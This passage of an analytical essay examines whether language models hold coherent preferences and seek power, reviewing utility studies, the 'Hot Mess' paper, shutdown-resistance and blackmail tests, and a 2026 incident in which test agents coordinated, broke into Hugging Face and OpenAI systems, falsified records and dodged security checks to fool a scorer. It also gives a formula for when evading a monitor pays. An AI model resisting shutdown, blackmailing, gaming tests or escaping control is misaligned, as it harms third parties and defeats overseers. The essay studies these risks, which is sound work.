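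The test is strict because a dip at any of the six steps counts as a failure. If each step independently had an 8 percent chance of a dip, a model would pass only about 60 percent of the time. Most curves did rise overall. The test is also too lenient on models that never choose the ladder's outcome, however good that outcome gets, because they pass easily. Claude Opus 4.6's curves were unusually flat, so its high score may partly reflect how little the steps affected its choices.

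Models' consistency varied by subject. With reasoning, they passed 89 percent of the time on life and species but only 39 percent on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from. If so, a more capable model could become better at representing all sides of a dispute without settling on one.

The setting can also change a model's preferences. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but about 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings.

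The exchange rate between two outcomes, which is the ratio of their utilities, changed more. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model, was also the most sensitive to its setting, with a figure of 3.68 compared with 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B. It ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing a death for six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, but for none when it had no task.

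This sensitivity isn't necessarily incoherent. A model might choose what a typical Reddit user would choose because that makes its Reddit post more convincing. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its estimate of what the user expects. Either way, a utility function fitted in one setting poorly predicts the trade-offs a model will make in another.

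Reasoning also affects the rates at which models trade some people's lives for others'. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o implicitly traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In a comment quoted under *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, Mazeika said that letting models reason first brought such rates much closer to one to one. The original figures may therefore describe a model's immediate answers better than the decisions it would make after reasoning.

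### Random and systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure something else. They ask whether a model that fails at a task fails in the same way each time, and they split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time also has an average squared error of 9, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. They argue that an AI system pursuing the wrong goal would show mostly bias, while the failures of a system with mostly variance would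 be more like industrial accidents.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions take more reasoning, but this could explain only part of the rise, because long attempts at a question were still much more error-incoherent than short attempts at the same question, with similar accuracy.

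But long reasoning may be a symptom of confusion rather than its cause. When the researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts also reduced it, but an agent acting in the world usually can't go back and try again.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models showed less error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a function. As the networks got bigger, their bias fell faster than their variance. In a separate survey about various animals, humans, organizations and AI systems, respondents rated the more intelligent ones as less coherent, but these ratings reflect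 only the respondents' impressions.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blog post, objects that the measure does not account for the size of errors. If the correct answer is 10, a model that answers 9.9 half the time and 10.1 half the time has an error-incoherence of 1, even though its answers are nearly right. A superhuman system could get the same score. The post also points out that larger Gemma 3 models were less error-incoherent on four of the five groups of questions.

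In replies to the post, people who worked on the paper agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. One of them defended the main conclusion, saying that a model whose unintended goals change from one attempt to the next is less dangerous than one that always pursues the same goal. The same person said that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, but that is true only if the test gives the schemer a reason to act on its goal. A schemer that behaved well on exam questions would show no bias.

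*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that error-incoherence also mixes failures with different causes and remedies. The hot mess paper's most reliable finding is that mistakes vary more when models reason or act for longer. This doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can rank outcomes with perfect consistency and still give a different wrong answer each time someone asks it a physics question it can't solve.

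### From consistent answers to long tasks

A consistent ranking of outcomes makes a model dangerous only if the model acts on it. Mazeika and colleagues took a step toward testing this by asking open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. More than 60 percent of the time, the largest models named the option to which they had given the highest utility. So two ways of asking about a preference often agree, but the test didn't require the models to act on their preferences.

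They also tested whether models value things as means to an end. In each of 20 scenarios, a situation such as working hard could lead to a good outcome such as a promotion. If the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a situation with a 70 percent chance of success should be worth 0.7. More capable models' utilities fit this pattern better, and the fit was much worse when the probabilities were unrealistic. This is evidence that models recognize useful means, which is necessary for instrumental convergence. But the result is closer to Thorstad's Goal Realization than to Goal Pursuit, because the models don't have to do anything to obtain those means.

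When models do have to act, their consistent preferences may have little to do with outcomes in the world. Wang and colleagues offered models a choice between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Models were more likely to choose the short version when the task was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative. The difference was larger in more capable models. A dislike of tedious work is a consistent preference, but it is about what the model does and gives it little reason to gather resources.

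*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) used a different test, in which eight models played games where the highest-scoring choice carried a penalty, such as shutdown. The models' choices clearly tracked the size of the penalty in 23 of 48 combinations of model and scenario. The other 25 aren't all evidence of incoherence, since a model with a stronger preference for points than for avoiding any of the penalties will always take the points. Wang and colleagues also cite Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to use models' preferences as an incentive for better work but found no reliable effect.

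None of these experiments had a model make a long series of trades, each starting from the result of the last. Buchanan and Foster's models chose once from each menu, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model would notice that its trades were leading back to where it started and stop. Separate answers to each question also don't show whether a model can keep to one aim through hundreds of steps, the ability that matters for Soares's threshold. Several critics of *The Hot Mess of AI* pointed out that AI companies are trying hard to improve that ability.

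A commenter under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* suggested distinguishing *relative coherence*, how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could, from *absolute coherence*, the ability to combine many actions toward some task. Google is probably less coherent in the relative sense than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can do far more. An AI system could likewise waste much of its effort by its own standards and still be effective enough to take power from people. Tests of preference consistency mostly measure something like relative coherence, so a poor score doesn't show that a model would be bad at carrying out a long plan.

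## Whether language models already seek power

In tests, and in at least one serious real incident, language models have blocked their own shutdown or broken into systems that were off limits. A model might do this because power would help with many goals it could have later. It might also do this because it helps with its current task, or because similar actions earned reward in training, whether or not they help now.

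Training can give a model very odd habits. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, a blog post from July 2026, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 on about 5 percent of unrelated questions. The sum didn't help with any goal the model could have had, but training had apparently somehow rewarded using the calculator.

These explanations predict different behavior when circumstances change. A model that seeks power only as a step toward one task should stop once this no longer helps with the task. A model that does so out of habit may continue anyway, especially in situations that resemble training. A model that seeks power in general should gather access it has no present use for and try to keep it when its task is over.

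### Shutdown and blackmail tests

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reviews what he considers the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance, run by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization. They gave 13 leading models a series of math problems. Each model had to run a command to get the next problem, and partway through it learned that running the command again would start a script that switched it off. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

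Thorstad doesn't find it surprising that the models resisted shutdown, because they had instructions to finish the problems and no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt them. An added instruction to comply with shutdown cut resistance to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when told explicitly to shut down even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2 percent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

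Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, also tried telling three leading models how to shut themselves down, which was to keep asking for the next problem, and none resisted. Resistance also disappeared when they explained that they were shutting the model down to wipe it and replace it with a more capable one.

A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more, not less, after learning this. Most of the resistance therefore looks like an attempt to finish the problems by models that were unsure which of two instructions took priority. This explanation fits Grok 4 less well, since it usually resisted even when the instructions were fairly clear.

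This narrow explanation is compatible with instrumental convergence, since Omohundro's chess machine also resists shutdown only because it has a game to finish. The results do count against a self-preservation drive too strong for instructions to override, because the testers overrode the resistance without much effort.

Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer much about catastrophic risk from the test. It covers a single task in which nobody could be harmed, clearer instructions weaken the result, and the problem lies mostly with one model, Grok 4. The last point holds only for the versions that explicitly instruct the model to comply. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. More importantly, Thorstad observes that resisting an interruption is different from resisting shutdown when continuing would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would badly set back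 many goals, so an agent with one of those goals would have a reason to accept shutdown to prevent it.

The best-known test of this sort comes from Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* research. As Thorstad describes it, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails. The model could work out from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown.

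Claude 4 chose blackmail, which its instructions hadn't mentioned, and that takes more planning than running a command again. But the researchers had supplied both a threat to the model and an affair it could use as leverage, as a thriller writer would, so the model may have continued the story in the obvious way. Researchers can vary the emails, for example by keeping the affair and removing the threat, but even a model that blackmails people only when they threaten it might be imitating fiction.

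### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill. In each task, an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a string of text that proves it succeeded. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model involved was a research model that the company never intended to release, and the test ran without many of the safeguards used in its public products.

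OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records over six days: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them set up a shared message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) recalls expecting something much smaller, such as a few agents that had each happened to escape.

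Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. People outside OpenAI at first assumed that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but the investigators found that the agents already had them. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had also read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating.

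The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had found its flag, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had, and their days of hacking gained them nothing on the test.

Many of the agents stopped running on July 12, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network. By July 19, when a security alert led OpenAI to intervene, the agents had full administrator access to one of its research clusters. The outside investigation didn't cover this second stage. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says the public evidence is consistent with the agents having set up lasting copies of themselves inside OpenAI, though he doubts they did.

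### What the agents were after

Most of the evidence about motives suggests that the agents were motivated by the test itself. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and many of its tasks are impossible to solve in the permitted way. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a task in this group was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as any other task. If the agents had been seeking power in general, those with easier tasks should have joined in more often, although they probably finished sooner and had less time to find the board.

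Wijk and colleagues also had an AI model categorize the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
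| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Information about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent of the agents. The researchers didn't have time to check this sorting in detail.

The 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials are the best evidence of power seeking that goes beyond an agent's own task. OpenAI says that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to pursue access, information and credentials that might be useful to the whole group. This looks like literal instrumental convergence, since agents with different tasks all turned to the same means. However, they were all trying to pass the same test under what they thought were the same rules, so their goals varied far less than the wide range of final goals Bostrom describes.

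What happened to the access is more informative. One of the main coordinators on the message board hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software in its task. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that sought access only to complete a task should behave this way, while an agent that wanted power in general would have had good reason to keep its access to a major company's servers. The later attack on OpenAI's network might change this conclusion, but nobody has published a comparable study of the agents' reasoning during it.

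Some agents volunteered to end their own runs, or to risk failing their tasks, so that others could learn from the result. One had plenty of time left, but it had already seen its flag and believed the scorer would fail it for that. It wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." If an agent cares whether tests get passed, including by other agents, it has reason to give up a run that can't succeed. Omohundro's argument also treats self-preservation only as a means, so an agent should abandon it when it stops being useful. The sacrifices are much harder to explain by a desire to survive for its own sake.

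The agent's use of the word "utility" doesn't show that it was maximizing anything, because language models are trained on a great deal of economics. Another agent's decision is better evidence of maximizing. It had prepared to tamper with the scoring of its own task, but dropped the plan after estimating that tampering would help in fewer than 5 percent of cases and might have more than a 20 percent chance of ruining its result. An expected utility maximizer with the goal of passing would have done the same, at least in this one choice.

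OpenAI says the group as a whole was not "a perfectly coherent intelligence", and describes agents that blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting.

Training explains much of this. OpenAI found that probing of forbidden parts of the environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced the probing. Unauthorized messages between agents also became more common, which OpenAI attributes to other training that allowed agents to cooperate. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel 2026) reports that OpenAI was training the model to work with other agents and to keep trying when a problem feels impossible, such as a mathematical conjecture that has been open for decades. Agents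 trained this way would be likely to join a group project and refuse to give up, whether or not they had considered how power could be useful.

The behavior may have come from both habit and calculation. In Carlsmith's inequality, an agent goes rogue if doing so looks better to it than its best alternative. If an agent can't pass by permitted means and training has discouraged it from giving up, its best alternative is worth almost nothing to it. Even a small chance of fooling the scorer is then enough to make going rogue look better, unless the agent has strong inhibitions.

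Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some called it unethical. A few refused to take part. One asked the group whether it could email a real researcher to request access to a dataset, and another vetoed the idea as manipulation. But Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, noting that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

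The agents worked hard to get past automated security checks and to falsify records they thought the scorer would read, but they rarely reasoned about hiding from people. This counts against the idea that they were carrying out a long-term plan to escape human control, which would require hiding from people above all. The evidence is weaker because the three people reviewing the material had far too much to read and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself joined the attack, to analyze most of it. They saw no sign that the model lied to them but said they couldn't rule it out.

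OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. So the tendency depends heavily on the setting, which is what we would expect from a trained habit, but also from a model that behaves well only when it seems to be dealing with the public.

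### Incidents with Anthropic's models

Anthropic's models have done this too. Häggström notes in *Going rogue* that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models under test reached the internet and broke into other organizations' systems, the earliest in April 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, a Claude Mythos model also came across the answer key to a test it was taking. Anthropic was trying out a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the output suggested that the model was considering how to hide what it had done, so it seems to have known it was breaking the rules.

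*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) mentions a similar incident from July 2026, in which an Anthropic model manipulated people during a cybersecurity test. That alone doesn't show what the model's goal was, since manipulating people can help with a narrow task as well as with gaining power in general.

Platformer reports that every model in a recent cybersecurity study by the UK AI Security Institute tried to cheat at least some of the time. This suggests that the tendency behind the Hugging Face attack is not unique to OpenAI's models, though cheating on a test is usually a much smaller step than attacking another company.

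### Whether the models "went rogue"

Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity whom Häggström quotes, argues that OpenAI's models did not go rogue or develop an agenda of their own. In his account, people built a test that measured success by whether the model reached an objective. They also relaxed the usual controls and underestimated how good the model would be at finding an unexpected route. In *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, Breunig (2026) likewise complains that news coverage exaggerated what the models decided and hid what their developers did. He points out that an OpenAI job listing describes the company's agents as persistent, proactive and able to collaborate with other agents, the qualities that made the attack possible.

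Häggström accepts nearly all the facts in Buckley's account but thinks the conclusion is misleading. He compares the incident to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them. That AI also keeps its original goal, and it is dangerous because it pursues that goal so competently. He argues that "didn't go rogue" shouldn't reassure anyone if it is also true of a machine that destroys the world. Astral Codex Ten makes the same argument and adds that chatbots seemed to have removed this danger for a while, but training on long tasks was always likely to bring it back.

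This is a good answer to Buckley, because instrumental convergence has always been about the means to a goal, whoever chose the goal. But the comparison with paperclips overlooks that an agent that wants a passing grade can finish, while a machine could want unlimited paperclips and so always have a use for more resources. The agent may still want to be more certain that it has passed, but each extra bit of access is worth less than the last, and the Hugging Face agents did drop lines of work that weren't helping. In Thorstad's terms, the incident is strong evidence that language models pursue useful means, sometimes by harmful methods. It is much weaker evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that they would go on until people had permanently lost control.

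If Häggström is right that this was instrumental convergence, then instrumental convergence doesn't require agents to be close to optimal. These agents were wrong about the scorer, got in one another's way, and spent days on work that couldn't raise their scores. This fits Turner and Tadepalli's argument that power-seeking tendencies extend to imperfect agents. People who cite the incident therefore can't claim that the theory is only about superintelligence, and they have to count well-behaved agents of similar ability as evidence too.

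Some observers thought the agents looked surprisingly like ideal agents. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) calls the incident "exactly what has been predicted" and says that readers would have rejected it as fiction because the AIs were "too idealized". The willingness to sacrifice a hopeless run does resemble something from a decision theory paper. But a group doesn't necessarily behave like a textbook maximizer just because some of its agents reason like one, and the theorems don't cover 1,200 agents that have to cooperate.

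### Explanations from training

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) explains the attack by what training rewards. In the paper's model, an agent gets a reward for completing its mission and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Whenever breaking the rule has a higher expected reward than following it, training favors treating safety rules as obstacles.

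A simple version of the condition shows why impossible tasks matter so much. Suppose success earns 1 point, an agent succeeds with probability *p* if it follows the rules and *q* if it breaks them, and the monitor catches a violation with probability *d* and imposes a penalty *C*. Breaking the rules pays if

*q* − *dC* > *p*.

If *q* is 0.9, *d* is 0.1 and *C* is 5, breaking the rules is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. On an ordinary task where *p* is 0.6, the agent does better by following them. On an impossible task *p* is 0, so the agent does better by breaking them, even though the monitor and penalty are the same. If further training teaches the agent to evade the monitor half the time it would have been caught, *d* falls to 0.05 and breaking the rules is worth 0.65, so the agent does better by breaking them on the ordinary task too. Baum therefore warns that more training can make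 a system less safe.

Baum also argues that training a model separately to respect safety rules may not solve the problem, because the model can learn to respect them only in situations that resemble that training. It might show a good understanding of the rules when asked about them but fail to apply them when it is about to launch an attack.

The argument doesn't assume an optimal or coherent agent. The optimization happens during training, and the agent may just end up with whatever habits scored well, as Turner's account of reinforcement learning suggests. The prediction depends on rewards, penalties and the quality of the monitor, all of which developers can measure or change. It doesn't depend on how many possible goals would favor power.

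Explanations like this give some support to Arepo's criticism of using instrumental convergence to explain the Hugging Face attack. The training record accounts for details that the general thesis of instrumental convergence doesn't, such as why the agents were so cooperative and so preoccupied with the scorer. The thesis would also have led many people to expect the agents to protect themselves, not volunteer to end their runs. If training explains everything the agents did, arguments about ideal agents add nothing to the explanation.

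Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis probably does help explain what the agents did. A habit of persistence explains why they kept trying, but not why so many of their efforts went into credentials, internet access and control of other computers. They sought these because they are useful for getting past almost any obstacle on a computer network, which is an instance of the first half of Bostrom's thesis. OpenAI had also seen signs of forbidden communication and internet access in late May, six weeks before the attack, and didn't foresee where they would lead. Someone who took instrumental convergence seriously might have worried sooner, though they could not have used the thesis to estimate how likely the attack was.

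Taylor's idea of misguided power-seeking fits the incident at least as well as either explanation alone. The agents were extremely good at hacking, where it is easy to tell whether a step has worked, and poor at judging whether the whole project made sense. Cotra nevertheless regards the attack as more than halfway to a full AI takeover, in a passage that Platformer quotes. Cotra worries about another jump in the scale of cooperation between agents, in how deceptive they are, and in how ambitious and long-term their unintended goals are. Agents could change in all of these ways without becoming closer to optimal, even if their judgment remained bad.

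OpenAI's response will help test the competing explanations. The company is expanding training that rewards agents for recognizing that a task is broken and then asking for clarification or stopping. If the agents tried to break out mainly to pass an impossible test, such attempts should become rare after this training, even when the usual safeguards are off. That explanation will be much harder to defend if the attempts continue among agents that can get full marks by stopping.
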